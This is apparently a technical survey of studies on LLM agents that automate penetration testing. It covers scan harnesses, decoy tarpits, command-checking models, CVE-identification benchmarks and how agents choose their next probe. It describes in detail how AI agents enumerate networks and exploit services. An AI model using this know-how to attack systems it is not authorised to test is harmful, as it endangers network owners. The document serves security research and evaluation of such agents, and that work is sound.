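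More time would help Llama little, because its context window is also too small. In the host-by-host loop, the harness puts everything it has recorded about the network into each new prompt. At 1,000 machines the prompt approaches 16,000 tokens, but Llama's context window in this setup held 4,096. The harness has to cut off the excess, so the model chooses its next command from an incomplete record.

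Llama was already a weak planner on the real test network, where only three of its 38 proposals were useful and 19 repeated earlier work. The simulation therefore sets the share of useful proposals at 8%, or 2% once the prompt overflows. At the 2% rate, 49 loops in ten minutes produce about one useful command per run, which explains the recall of 0.0%. Covering 1,000 machines at the same rate would take about a week.

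Even on a smaller network, one machine can overflow the model's context window. On the simulated network of 100 machines, a single decoy that appeared to have hundreds of open ports increased later prompts from 2,248 tokens to 4,812, which exceeded the window. The decoy could therefore impair the model's decisions about all the other machines.

The stronger model's longest prompt was about 16,200 tokens, well within its assumed context window of at least 128,000, so its drop to 5.4% was due entirely to lack of time. On large networks, lack of time therefore reduced both models' recall, and only the small model was also limited by its context window. A leading model would also run out of context on a much larger network, or if its harness pasted in raw scan output instead of a compact list.

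The batched loop avoids overflow by keeping the full record out of the prompt. Later prompts contain a short summary of the network and the machines in the current batch. The harness caps Llama's batches at 162 machines so the text always fits. Incalmo, a harness for attacks on networks of several machines, also stores the state of the network outside the prompt.

The drop from 8% to 2% is a setting in the simulation, so the study doesn't show how much a truncated record would impair a real model. The growth of the prompt is a firmer result because it follows from the number of machines and the fact that the harness repeats the full record every time.

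### Decoys that stall the scanner

The simulated networks contained tarpits, which are decoy machines designed to waste a scanner's time. The two smaller networks had one each, and the largest had ten. Each tarpit advertised 780 open ports. When the agent tried to fingerprint the services behind them, the tarpit stalled the scan until it timed out after 300 seconds, half the time available for the run.

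The stronger model's batched loop lost 300 seconds this way in all 20 runs on 10 machines and all 20 on 100 machines. Llama's batched loop did so in 12 runs on 10 machines and five on 100. Batching doesn't prevent the delay because a batch can't finish before its slowest machine, so a single decoy delays the results for every machine in the batch.

None of this affected port recall, which was 100% in all of those settings. The agent had found the real ports before it began fingerprinting, and the decoys took time only from fingerprinting. The recall figures therefore don't reflect the harm the decoys did. The agent would deliver a complete list of ports, but perhaps with many of the services behind them still unidentified.

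At 1,000 machines no run lost time to a decoy. This was only because the ten minutes ran out before any agent reached one.

### Checking each command before it runs

The study mainly aimed to find out whether a second model should check the agent's commands. The researchers used Laya, a small model that takes a proposed command and, in a fraction of a second, returns only the probability that it is worth running. If that probability is too low to be decisive, the harness passes the command to a slower language model that acts as a judge.

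When checking is on, the main model generates three commands or plans at a time, and the harness runs the first one that passes. If none passes, the harness requests a new set from the model and includes the rejected ones in the prompt.

This helped Llama when it worked host by host on a small network. On 10 machines, its port recall rose from 75.5% to 89.0%, and it achieved complete discovery in 12 of 20 runs, up from four. On 100 machines, recall rose from 5.9% to 9.9%, which is still very poor.

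Having three proposals helps because, if each has an 8% chance of being useful, the chance that at least one is useful is 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%. But the checks and extra prompting made each loop much longer, and the number of loops on 10 machines fell from 117 to 48. The expected number of useful commands therefore rises only from about nine to about eleven. On a network of 10 machines, those two extra commands can be enough to find all of the ports instead of most of them.

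The stronger model had much less to gain, because 85% of its proposals were already useful. Three tries bring that figure close to 100%, an improvement by a factor of only 1.17, and the delay outweighed it. On 100 machines, the model's host-by-host recall fell from 52.2% to 47.6%. On 10 machines, it still found every port but took 135 seconds, up from 126. In batches, it took 44 seconds, up from 39.

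At 1,000 machines, checking also reduced Llama's recall in batches from 91.6% to 83.3%. The stronger model's recall fell from 100% to 99.0%, which could be due to chance. Laya took only about half a second per loop. The judge accounted for most of the checking time, adding 1.2 to 3.1 seconds, so the researchers varied how often the harness called it.

| Proposals sent to the judge | Share of the 600 seconds spent on checks | Change in Llama's port recall (1,000 machines, batches) |
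|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | +2.4 points |
| 25% (the default) | 13.6% | −8.3 points |
| 50% | 23.4% | −19.3 points |

The gain in the first row isn't statistically significant. Even an ideal checker, nearly instant and never wrong, added only 3.0 points, which wasn't significant either. Making Laya faster while still sending a quarter of the proposals to the judge recovered just two points.

Checking was most useful against decoys. On the two smaller networks, it reduced the number of runs that lost 300 seconds to at most five out of 20 in any setting. This suggests checking only slow commands. Checking a command during host discovery may take longer than running it, but a fingerprinting scan can waste five minutes, so a check that takes a few seconds is worthwhile. Örsdemir and colleagues propose a similar design, though under it a weak model would lose the benefit of proposing several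 commands during the earlier stages.

The paper also acknowledges that a simple rule might work just as well as a checking model. A harness could skip machines that appear to have hundreds of open ports and refuse to repeat a scan it has already run. This would probably catch every decoy in the simulation without an extra model. The study didn't test such a rule, so it doesn't show that a checking model is worth adding instead of a few lines of ordinary code. On a real network, the rule could skip an important machine, because a firewall can make one appear to have hundreds of open ports.

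### Measured and assumed values

The researchers simulated both the model and the network to get the 5.4% and 100% figures, and did not run a leading commercial model against 1,000 real machines. They assumed that the stronger model takes 6 seconds to reply, that 85% of its proposals are useful and that 10% repeat earlier work. They also assumed the scan times for many of the servers and the small overhead of adding a machine to a batch.

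Laya's figures are also assumptions, even though the researchers ran the real model on their test network. The simulation assumes that Laya rejects 90% of attempts to scan a known decoy, so its success against decoys in the results partly reflects that rate. A checker that recognized half of the decoys would have saved much less time.

For Llama, the researchers measured the basic reply time, the size of the context window and the quality of its proposals. The quality estimate is based on only 38 proposals, three of them useful, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 21%. The benefit of checking depends heavily on that rate. Repeating each setting 20 times doesn't narrow the range, because every run uses the same assumed rate. The repeats show how much chance affects the simulated outcome, but they don't test whether the simulation's settings are right.

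The simulation's design also helps explain the perfect host recall, since every simulated machine within range answered the first sweep. On a real network, a firewall can hide machines from the sweep, and an agent that relied only on the sweep would never scan their ports.

The case for batching depends least on these assumptions. The scripted stand-in ran out of time even with no model to slow it down, and scanners handle many machines in parallel. The size of batching's advantage is much less certain. The researchers plan to test the system next on a real network, where lost packets and indirect routes would lengthen the scans and a commercial model's reply time would vary between requests.

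## Identifying software versions and known weaknesses

Once an agent has a list of open ports, it has to work out what software runs on each one and which known weaknesses that software might have. This takes several steps, and the agent can make a mistake at any of them.

### From an open port to a list of CVEs

A CVE is an entry, with its own identifier, in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. To get from a port to a list of CVEs, a scanner or agent first works out the product and version from the service's replies. It then converts them to a standard name in CPE, the naming scheme used by the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The "Apache httpd 2.4.52" in the invented scan becomes "apache:http_server:2.4.52".

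The last step of the lookup is to compare version numbers. CyberDefenders' *Backporting*, a glossary page from a training firm, gives the example of an NVD record that covers OpenSSL "up to but excluding 3.0.14", so a tool that finds version 3.0.13 reports it as vulnerable.

Each match is only a candidate. The vulnerability database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists a flaw in Apache versions from 2.4.30 to just before 2.4.66, so the server in the invented scan matches. The flaw affects certificate renewal. After about 30 days of failed renewals, Apache starts retrying without delay. A server that gets its certificates some other way would match by version but not have the problem. The tester still has to check the target against each candidate's conditions, such as the operating system, the features in use and whether an outsider can reach the affected page.

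### Where the match goes wrong

If an administrator has removed the version from a banner, a lookup returns every CVE recorded for the product, and if the version is false, the lookup returns the wrong CVEs. *A Scan-Based Analysis of Internet-Exposed IoT Devices Using Shodan Data* (2026) lists other reasons scan data is often incomplete or noisy, including reverse proxies, which answer on behalf of the servers behind them. It notes that many studies nevertheless match banners directly to vulnerability records.

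A tool that guesses the service from the port number may mistake a web console on an unusual port for a database and look up CVEs for the wrong product.

A web server can also host several applications, and a scan may not identify the one with the relevant weakness, as happened to GPT-4o in AutoPenBench.

Back-ported fixes cause false alarms even when the agent reads the version correctly, because some tools check only the version number, as Red Hat's *Backporting Security Fixes* explains. SecurityScorecard's *What is Backporting?* recommends checking the installed package's change log on the machine or the distributor's security tracker.

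An agent probing from outside can't read the change log, but it may be able to use the tracker if it knows the distribution and the exact package release. The scan sometimes contains clues to these. Ubuntu 22.04 ships with both Apache 2.4.52 and OpenSSH 8.9p1, the two versions in the invented scan, so an agent could reasonably suspect that the machine runs Ubuntu and has security fixes that its version numbers don't show. It still couldn't tell whether the administrator had installed the updates, so it should report the machine as "possibly affected, patch level unknown".

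### Ground-truth injection

In June 2026, Yu and colleagues published the most direct test so far of whether agents can identify the right CVE for a target. They built 70 web targets, each with a known vulnerability and running in its own container. The largest group, 27 targets, had injection flaws, in which a server runs commands hidden in its input. The rest had weak access control, unsafe file handling, unsafe handling of stored data objects, or configuration and logic errors.

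In the first phase, the agent had to investigate the target and name the CVE. If it failed, the harness put the correct identifier into the prompt and the agent went on to the second phase, exploitation. Yu and colleagues call this ground-truth injection and use it to prevent error masking.

The score for the first phase is targeted vulnerability recall, the share of targets whose CVE the agent named. The score for the second phase is the share of targets that the agent then exploited, whether it had named the CVE itself or been told it.

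The researchers tested two open-source agents, Hexstrike-AI and CyberStrikeAI, on all 70 targets with both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They then tested those two and three other agents on 50 of the targets, with Gemini 3 Pro only. Each agent ran once with only the model's own knowledge and once with a knowledge base the researchers supplied.

| Agent and model | Targets | CVE named, unaided | Exploited, unaided | CVE named, with knowledge base | Exploited, with knowledge base |
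|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI, Gemini 3 Pro | 70 | 54.3% | 61.4% | 87.1% | 81.4% |
| Hexstrike-AI, GPT-5 | 70 | 47.1% | 54.3% | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| CyberStrikeAI, Gemini 3 Pro | 70 | 61.4% | 55.7% | 84.3% | 77.1% |
| CyberStrikeAI, GPT-5 | 70 | 45.7% | 44.3% | 87.1% | 64.3% |
| Hexstrike-AI, Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 54.0% | 66.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| CyberStrikeAI, Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 58.0% | 58.0% | 86.0% | 80.0% |
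| RedAmon, Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 56.0% | 58.0% | 86.0% | 74.0% |
| Decepticon, Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 48.0% | 48.0% | 88.0% | 70.0% |
| NeuroSploit, Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 52.0% | 54.0% | 84.0% | 62.0% |

Without help, each agent named the CVE on roughly half of its targets. The five agents have quite different designs, but the best and worst were only five targets apart on the 50 they shared. The paper gives one count per configuration and doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

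The paper's summary misleadingly compares an exploitation rate of up to 90%, from a run with the knowledge base, with a reconnaissance rate of about 50%, from runs without it. Most of the gap disappears under equal conditions. Without the knowledge base, only Hexstrike-AI was clearly better at exploiting targets than at identifying them. With it, no agent exploited more targets than it identified, and most exploited noticeably fewer.

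The 51 masked cases, which the paper reports alongside the comparison on 50 targets, are better evidence. Assuming they cover all five agents in that comparison, the agents named the CVE in 134 of 250 unaided attempts, and exploited the target in 51 of the other 116 (44%) after the harness told them the CVE. They exploited the target in 142 attempts overall, so they succeeded in 91 of the 134 where they had identified the CVE themselves (68%).

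A test that scored only the final result would have recorded 91 successes (36%) instead of 142 (57%), so masking hid over a third of the successful exploits. The agents succeeded less often on targets they had failed to identify, which suggests that these targets were also harder to exploit. Alternatively, an agent that identifies the CVE itself may pick up useful details that a bare identifier doesn't provide.

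### Naming a CVE and identifying a version

To succeed in the test behind the "about 50%" figure, an agent had to name a particular CVE, not just identify the software. It could find the port, the product and the exact version and still fail by naming a different CVE for the same release. One test environment that Yang and colleagues built around ShowDoc, a tool for sharing documents, has 37 CVEs, so an agent that fingerprinted it perfectly would still have many to choose from.

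Some weaknesses don't depend on the software version. For their access-control targets, Yu and colleagues give the typical example of a Redis database that anyone can use without a password. The administrator's settings cause this exposure, and the agent has to try connecting to find it.

An agent can also name the right CVE without identifying the version, by recognizing a product known mainly for one serious flaw and guessing. The targets came from Vulhub and Vulfocus, two public collections of deliberately vulnerable software, so a model's training data may well have included descriptions of them. The agents could therefore have identified a larger or smaller share of versions than of CVEs.

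The paper doesn't report precision, so an agent that listed ten CVEs for each target, one of them right, could get full marks.

Yu and colleagues blame most of the failures on the agents' handling of long, messy scan output. This is plausible and fits the trouble that smaller models have with crowded context windows. But they don't report how many failures came from a missed page, a misidentified product, a wrong version or a wrong choice of CVE, and each of those needs a different fix. For example, a better fingerprint database would help agents identify products and versions, but it wouldn't help an agent that had the right version and picked the wrong CVE.

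The injected identifier is also a larger hint than good enumeration would provide. The agent can use it to determine which product to attack and which flaw to exploit, and the model may have learned the details from public descriptions. The masked cases therefore show that these agents could often exploit a target once they were given its vulnerability, but not that a complete list of services and versions would have been enough. For future tests of unknown vulnerabilities, Yu and colleagues suggest giving the agent only the affected page, the parameter and the general type of flaw.

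### A knowledge base matched to the test

With the knowledge base, recall on the 70 targets rose to between 80% and 87%. The gains ranged from 16 targets (CyberStrikeAI with Gemini 3 Pro) to 29 (the same agent with GPT-5). Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to matching fingerprints and version details during reconnaissance, and conclude that supplying explicit knowledge is a general way to reduce missed vulnerabilities.

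The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the researchers prepared the background knowledge together with the 70 targets. If that knowledge covers little beyond those targets, an agent can choose the right CVE from a short list that is sure to contain it instead of searching the whole public catalogue. Even a vague fingerprint may then be enough. The knowledge base also contains tested examples of how to exploit the vulnerabilities, which helps explain why exploitation improved too.

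A stronger test would use a knowledge base finished before the targets were chosen. A simpler one would add thousands of entries for unrelated software and measure how far recall fell. The paper reports neither, so the gain of 23 to 41 percentage points is best read as an upper limit on what such a knowledge base would add on an unfamiliar network.

A matched knowledge base is sometimes realistic. A company's own security team usually has some record of the software the company runs and could prepare entries for it. An outside tester without such a record should expect less benefit from a knowledge base.

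Even with this help, the agents failed to name the CVE on 9 to 14 of the 70 targets. If the knowledge base did cover every target, then in each failure the agent either didn't gather the right evidence from the target or didn't connect that evidence to the matching entry.

### PentestEval

Yang and colleagues took the opposite approach in PentestEval and left scanning out of the test. The benchmark has 346 tasks in 12 web environments modelled on real incidents, and the researchers used it to test nine models. Fixed tools collect information about each target. Four port scanners, including Nmap and Masscan, look for open ports, and other tools identify web applications and list their pages. Ordinary code combines the results into one structured profile, which every model receives.

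The models' first task is to gather weaknesses. Each model reads the target's profile and writes search queries, which software runs on the web until it finds nothing new. The second task is to filter a list of weaknesses by removing those whose conditions the target doesn't meet. For example, the model should remove a flaw that exists only on Windows if the profile shows Linux.

Three penetration testers independently worked through every environment, and a panel of five experts checked and merged their solutions into the reference answers. The testers' original lists for gathering agreed well, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The scores for gathering are precision, recall and Jaccard similarity, measured against the experts' list. Filtering has only a Jaccard score, which compares the weaknesses the model kept with those the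 experts kept.

| Model | Gathering: precision | Gathering: recall | Gathering: Jaccard | Filtering: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
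| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Claude 3.7 found the most weaknesses, but more than half of those it listed weren't on the experts' list. Qwen-Plus had the fewest false entries but missed more than half of the real weaknesses. The small differences between the top models mean little. When the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, GPT-4o's Jaccard score for gathering fell from 0.39 to 0.36, a drop as large as its lead over several other models.

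The newest of the nine models, GPT-OSS-120b, dates from August 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The types of error are more likely to remain useful.

### Missed applications and misread ranges

The models did far better with weaknesses that have a CVE than with those that don't. Across the 12 environments, the experts listed 83 weaknesses without a CVE, such as weak passwords and unsafe settings. The average model gathered about 105 such candidates, of which only about 12 were right. In the three environments with the lowest gathering scores, most of the weaknesses had no CVE. By the benchmark's counts, 208 of the 291 weaknesses have a CVE, so a flawless lookup of product versions would have found only about 71% of the total.

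Several models also overlooked the main application. One target ran JimuReport, a reporting tool built on the widely used Spring Boot framework. JimuReport has well-documented CVEs that let an attacker run commands on the server, but most of the models searched only for flaws in Spring Boot. DeepSeek-V3 found 89% of the weaknesses on this target, so the profile must have contained enough information to find most of them. GPT-4o-Mini found only 7%. Even when given scan results, a model can focus on the most familiar software and miss less familiar software that matters more.

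In filtering, about half of the errors came from misread version ranges. Some models placed ThinkPHP 5.0.20 outside the range 5.0.0 ≤ version ≤ 5.0.23, but got it right when the range was written in words. A harness can avoid this error by having ordinary code compare the numbers. The code must handle versions such as "8.9p1" correctly, and it can't detect a back-ported fix.

Filtering scores were higher overall, which isn't surprising because the model only has to choose from a list that already contains the right answers, much as it does with a matched knowledge base.

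Yang and colleagues tested how much gathering affects the final result by running GPT-4o through the stages in a fixed order, three times on each target. It completed the attack in 31% of the runs. Success rose to 50% when they replaced the weaknesses it had gathered with the experts' list, and to 53% when they also replaced the filtered list. Each setting had only 36 runs, so the first replacement added seven successes and the second added one.

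### What fixed collection leaves out

Yang and colleagues used fixed tools to collect information because standard tools can do this by following rules, while the later stages normally need an expert. The test is therefore realistic for a product that works the same way. It also compares models more fairly, because every model starts from the same evidence.

PentestEval's scores don't measure whether a model can find a port, choose a suitable scan or recognize an application from a raw reply, because tools have already done that work and arranged the results under clear headings. Yu and colleagues think agents fail mainly because scan output is long and disorganized, and PentestEval removes most of that difficulty. An agent that had to collect its own evidence would probably score lower.

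PentestEval's end-to-end tests also start every system from the finished profile. Their 31% success rate therefore excludes failures in the initial enumeration, which end-to-end results from most other benchmarks include.

The paper doesn't score the profile itself, although the researchers built the targets and could have compared the tools' list of services and versions with the real configuration. If the tools misread a version, every model would receive the same error and might lose marks for it. The paper also has no scripted baseline for gathering. A plain lookup of each product and version in the NVD would have shown how much the models add for the weaknesses that have a CVE.

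Neither study reports how often an agent identifies a version correctly. Yu and colleagues measure the whole process of reaching a CVE without dividing it into steps, and Yang and colleagues begin after the version is known. An evaluator could measure version accuracy by installing services with known versions, asking each agent for the product and version behind every port, and scoring the answers before any mention of CVEs.

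### Using models to write fingerprints

A language model can also help with identification before the scan, by writing the fingerprints that an ordinary scanner will use. Lansweeper, which sells inventory software, describes the manual version of this work in *From classical ML to LLM powered recognition*. An analyst looked for groups of devices that the software didn't recognize, searched manuals and support forums for clues, wrote a rule and sent it for review and testing. Most of this is reading and searching, which models do well.

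The best-known research system of this kind is BLMProbe (Tian, He and colleagues, 2025), which uses a language model to extract a label for an unknown device from web pages and to verify that label. If a device identifies itself clearly on one port, BLMProbe can then use that label for the less readable replies from the device's other ports. This helps with services that reply in binary codes instead of text.

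BLMProbe produced 488 new fingerprints, 59 of them for devices that use binary protocols, and updated 306 existing ones. Its reported accuracy of 95.86% is for classifying devices, not for identifying their software versions. A device's type or model isn't enough to determine its version, since two cameras of the same model can run different firmware, and a given flaw may be present in only one of them.

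In *What's on My Network?*, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, names the manufacturers of household devices from records of their network traffic. After extra training, it was right 98.69% of the time across 2,015 manufacturers, but only 90.73% when every manufacturer counted equally, so it did worse on the rare ones. A group of other language models produced the labels, so both figures partly measure agreement between models. Relying on recorded traffic makes sense because, as Ahmed and Huang (2025) note in *Large Language Models for Real‑World IoT Device Identification*, many devices don't answer active probes at all.

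Models are worse at identifying devices from arbitrary codes than from readable names. Fingerbank's *Research Q3-2026* (2026) compared the company's own identification service with recent general-purpose models. The models could often interpret a device's name, because names tend to include the maker or model. The hardest cases involved TCP signatures and JA3 hashes, which are short codes calculated from the way a program opens an encrypted connection. The models scored between 37% and 60% on these cases, while Fingerbank scored 83.7%. The company has an interest in that result, and the whole test had only 186 cases. Its explanation still makes sense, because a hash contains no clue to the manufacturer and identifying one means looking it up in a table.

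Writing fingerprint rules in advance, instead of asking a model during each scan, lets a person review each rule before anyone uses it. The scanner can then apply the rule to thousands of machines quickly and with the same result each time. But a wrong rule mislabels every machine it matches until someone notices.

### Identification by fixed rules in Automation-Exploit

Some agents don't use a language model for identification. *Automation-Exploit* (Andreucci and Castiglione, 2026) describes a system in which fixed rules identify the services, and language models plan and carry out the later stages of an attack. The system scans for open ports and then sends HTTP HEAD requests, which ask a web server for a page's headers without the page itself. A valid reply shows that a web service is running, whatever the port number. Other code converts the product and version to a CPE name and queries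 the NVD.

This is a sensible way to handle web servers on unusual ports, and it avoids the arithmetic errors in PentestEval, but it doesn't solve the other problems. The headers can be as incomplete or misleading as any banner, and they may describe a reverse proxy instead of the application behind it. The NVD lookup also has the same problem with back-ported fixes. For flaws with no CVE, a separate component uses a model to suggest things to try, such as a closer look at login and administration pages.

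Andreucci and Castiglione tested the whole system on eight single machines but didn't measure how often it identified a service or version correctly. They hypothesize that active requests reduce errors in reconnaissance. Their evidence is that reconnaissance took 77.2% of the total running time, about 13 hours across the eight tests, but running time doesn't measure accuracy. The figure also includes time the system spent downloading files from the targets, so it doesn't measure how long identification takes either.

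## Choosing the next probe

After a first scan, an agent can inspect one service more closely, widen the scan, repeat it with other settings, or stop. Every command takes time and uses part of the budget, and the agent can't know beforehand which will reveal something new.

### A worked example

Suppose a machine runs five services and the agent has three commands left after a default scan of 1,000 TCP ports. The scan found SSH on port 22, a web server on port 80 and an unidentified service on port 8443. It missed a database on TCP port 47100, which isn't among the default ports, and SNMP on UDP port 161. The agent's port recall so far is three out of five, or 60%. The machine and the times below are invented.

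| Next step | Time | Result on this machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a page from port 8443 | 1 second | Identifies an administration console |
| Fetch more pages from port 80 | 1 minute | May identify the application, but finds no new service |
| Scan all other TCP ports | 5 minutes | Finds the database |
| Scan the 100 most common UDP ports | 1 minute | Finds SNMP |
| Repeat the first scan more slowly | 2 minutes | Finds the same three services |
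| Stop | None | Leaves recall at 60% |

With three commands, the agent can run both wider scans and fetch a page from port 8443. It will then have found all five services and identified the unknown one. If it uses all three commands on port 80, it may learn a lot about that web server, but its recall stays at 60%.

The agent has to choose without seeing the last column. On a machine with no database, the long TCP scan would take five minutes and find nothing, although the agent could then report with more confidence that no other TCP ports were open. Repeating the first scan is unnecessary here, but it is the right choice when that scan ended in an error or lost many packets.

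The best next probe also depends on whether the goal is a complete list of services or a single flag. Most studies of agents' choices measured progress towards breaking into a machine, so they show which probes agents prefer but not how many services agents miss as a result.

### Fixing on the latest finding

*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines, with the work divided into 182 sub-tasks. A person ran the commands that each model suggested. Each model completed nine of the 12 port-scanning sub-tasks. They did worse at web enumeration, the search for pages and applications on a web server. GPT-4 completed eight of those 18 sub-tasks, and the other two completed four each.

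The models tended to pursue their most recent finding and neglect services they had found earlier. On one machine, the FTP server and the web server gave access to the same files, and the solution depended on noticing this. GPT-4 examined both services but never noticed the overlap. Losing earlier results was the most common cause of failure, affecting 74 of 195 failed trials. The models also suggested guessing passwords on nearly every service with a login, which is a poor use of a limited number of commands.

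To reduce these problems, Deng and colleagues built a system, also called PentestGPT, that keeps a written tree of tasks and their results. One model session updates the tree and picks the next task, another writes the commands, and a third condenses the output. In one run, a version scan left two options, the web server and SSH. The model picked the web server because web services are usually more vulnerable.

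With GPT-4, the system completed 138 sub-tasks. The paper gives two totals for GPT-4 alone, 87 and 95, so the improvement was either 59% or 45%. Without the session that maintains the tree, the system completed 74, fewer than GPT-4 alone. This comparison exaggerates the tree's value, because the remaining sessions produced long instructions that cluttered the model's context.

Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*, ran PentestGPT with two newer models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on 13 practice machines. They point out that the earlier study stopped testing a machine at the first failed sub-task. That study's low score for web enumeration may therefore include sub-tasks that the models never reached, another case of error masking. Isozaki and colleagues instead gave the model the correct command and result after each failure and continued the test.

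They also supplied a full TCP scan at the start and didn't score it, so their reconnaissance scores mostly measure what the models did after the scan. GPT-4o completed 29 of the 72 reconnaissance tasks and Llama completed 32, but each completed only three of the 15 on hard machines. With one trial per machine, the gap between the models means little. The scores may be too high, because when a model listed many possible enumeration commands, the person could pick one that would work.

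GPT-4o often stuck to one task even after five tries and a message that the method wasn't working. On one machine, it had lost track of the SSH service by the time it obtained an SSH login. Llama retained less information and never kept the target's address, but the researchers suspect that this made it more likely to change course.

The harness caused some of the forgetting, because each part of PentestGPT saw only the last five exchanges. Isozaki and colleagues tried three additions on two machines, using Llama. The original system completed six of 12 reconnaissance tasks, and adding a running summary and then a to-do list left the total at six. Adding search over a hacking guide raised it to seven. None of these changes clearly improved enumeration, and the to-do list sometimes made it worse. When one command returned a long list of files, the model added every file to its to-do list and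 kept working through them despite corrections.

### A planner that lists the options

By late 2025, general-purpose coding agents had overtaken these systems. The Northwestern University report *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on 120 vulnerable applications from the Vulhub collection. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better than all the earlier systems tested, including PentestGPT. Most systems managed basic scanning, and the large differences appeared afterwards. The coding agents Codex and Gemini Code Assist examined fewer possible ways in and could stay on one stalled command for a long time. Claude Code stopped stalled commands and could run several tasks at once.

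Claude Code's scanning was still erratic, covering every TCP port in one session, the top 1,000 in another, and its own list of common ports in a third. On the invented machine above, only the full scan would be sure to find the database. Claude Code also sometimes attacked an application without first checking its version, or abandoned a half-finished line of investigation for an unrelated one.

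Wang and colleagues built CHECKMATE to make these choices more systematic. It uses a classical planner, a conventional program that works from a list of known facts and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the facts it adds. For example, the action "inspect this web page" requires a known page address and may add the name of an application.

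CHECKMATE starts with only the target's address. The planner lists every action whose preconditions hold, and a language model picks one. The planner fills in a command template with details such as the address, and an agent runs the command. Either ordinary code or a language model converts the output into new facts, which make further actions possible. The cycle continues until the system reaches its goal or runs out of actions. Classical planners normally need every effect specified in advance, but a scan's findings can't be known beforehand, so CHECKMATE leaves those effects blank until the command has run.

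This design prevents two of Claude Code's mistakes, because a recorded service stays on the list of facts and the planner keeps offering the actions that apply to it. But the planner can offer only predefined actions, so an unfamiliar service may get no follow-up.

CHECKMATE obtained a working command session on 88% of the targets, and Wang and colleagues report that it improved on Claude Code's success rate by more than 20%. On 20 targets that both systems could complete, it averaged 7.75 minutes and $0.68, less than half the time and money Claude Code needed. It was also more consistent, succeeding in all three runs of every task, while Claude Code did so on 75% of tasks.

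On one target, a message server called ActiveMQ, CHECKMATE needed three steps and Claude Code needed 26, partly because of the probes they chose. CHECKMATE scanned all TCP ports, confirmed the version on a web page and broke in. Claude Code's first Nmap scan failed because it lacked administrator rights. Repeating the command with those rights would have worked, but Claude Code wrote its own scanning scripts instead. It tried the first 100 ports, then 1,000, then a list of common ports, before a wider scan found the server.

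The contrast partly reflects how steps are counted, since one CHECKMATE step can include a port scan, fingerprinting and several scripts. The full scan also came from a template the designers wrote. CHECKMATE's advantage here is good evidence for making the first wide scan a fixed rule, but weaker evidence about whether a planner chooses well among later probes.

### Breadth, depth and stopping too early

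PentestGPT's developers later measured its preference for depth in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). PentestGPT explored 3.2 branches per machine on average and went 12.4 steps down a branch before switching. Their new version explored 7.8 branches and switched after 5.1 steps. It took full control of up to 12 of the 13 machines in their benchmark, compared with at most eight for the original running on the same newer models.

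The new version calculates a difficulty score for each branch:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

H is the model's estimate of the remaining steps, scaled from 0 to 1 against the other branches. E is the strength of the evidence, C is the share of the context window already in use, and S is the success rate on that branch so far. If the score is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information. If it is below 0.3, the agent attacks. For scores in between, the model decides which to do. The agent drops a branch if its score stays above 0.8 after three attempts.

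For example, if the unidentified service on port 8443 looks like the longest of the available branches, H is 1. An open port with no known weakness has an E of 0.3. If the context window is 10% full and S starts at 0.5, the score is 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.63, so the agent keeps investigating. The score falls as the evidence improves and the estimated distance shrinks.

This rule is sensible for an attacker but poor for complete enumeration, because it estimates whether the agent knows enough to attack one service, not whether other services remain undiscovered. A full context window also raises the score, which can push the agent to do more reconnaissance and produce even more output.

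Agents can also stop too early. In *MazeRunner*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on ten machines that the training platform Hack The Box had released between February and April 2026, giving each run up to 20 million tokens. Claude Code often stopped well before that limit, with viable options unexplored. The new version of PentestGPT kept going but used much of its token budget on repeated or irrelevant commands. MazeRunner, the researchers' own system, completed 47.7% of the sub-tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 36.2% for PentestGPT and 34.2% for Claude Code. Some agents also stopped early on the live university network that Lin and colleagues used.

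Li and colleagues also measured breadth. They counted the branches beyond the first at each point where an agent's path divided, then added up the counts. An agent that investigated all three services from the invented scan would score two, and one that followed only the web server without branching would score zero. MazeRunner had the highest median score. But an agent that tried three attacks on one service would also score two, so the measure doesn't show how much of the network the agent covered.

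*Beyond Automation* (2026) compared human testers with and without access to a language model, and defined breadth as the number of separate machines or other assets on which a tester found at least one problem. With a model, 13 of 20 testers found something on the internal network, compared with three of 20 without one. These testers covered about the same number of assets in both groups, averaging 7.77 with a model and 8.00 without. The study also found that a high number of findings didn't necessarily mean broad coverage, since many can come from a few machines.

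### Missing knowledge or lost track

A model may choose a poor probe because it lacks information about which tool suits a service, and the remedy is better tools and reference material. It may also have failed to keep track of what it has already found and tried, in which case it needs better records.

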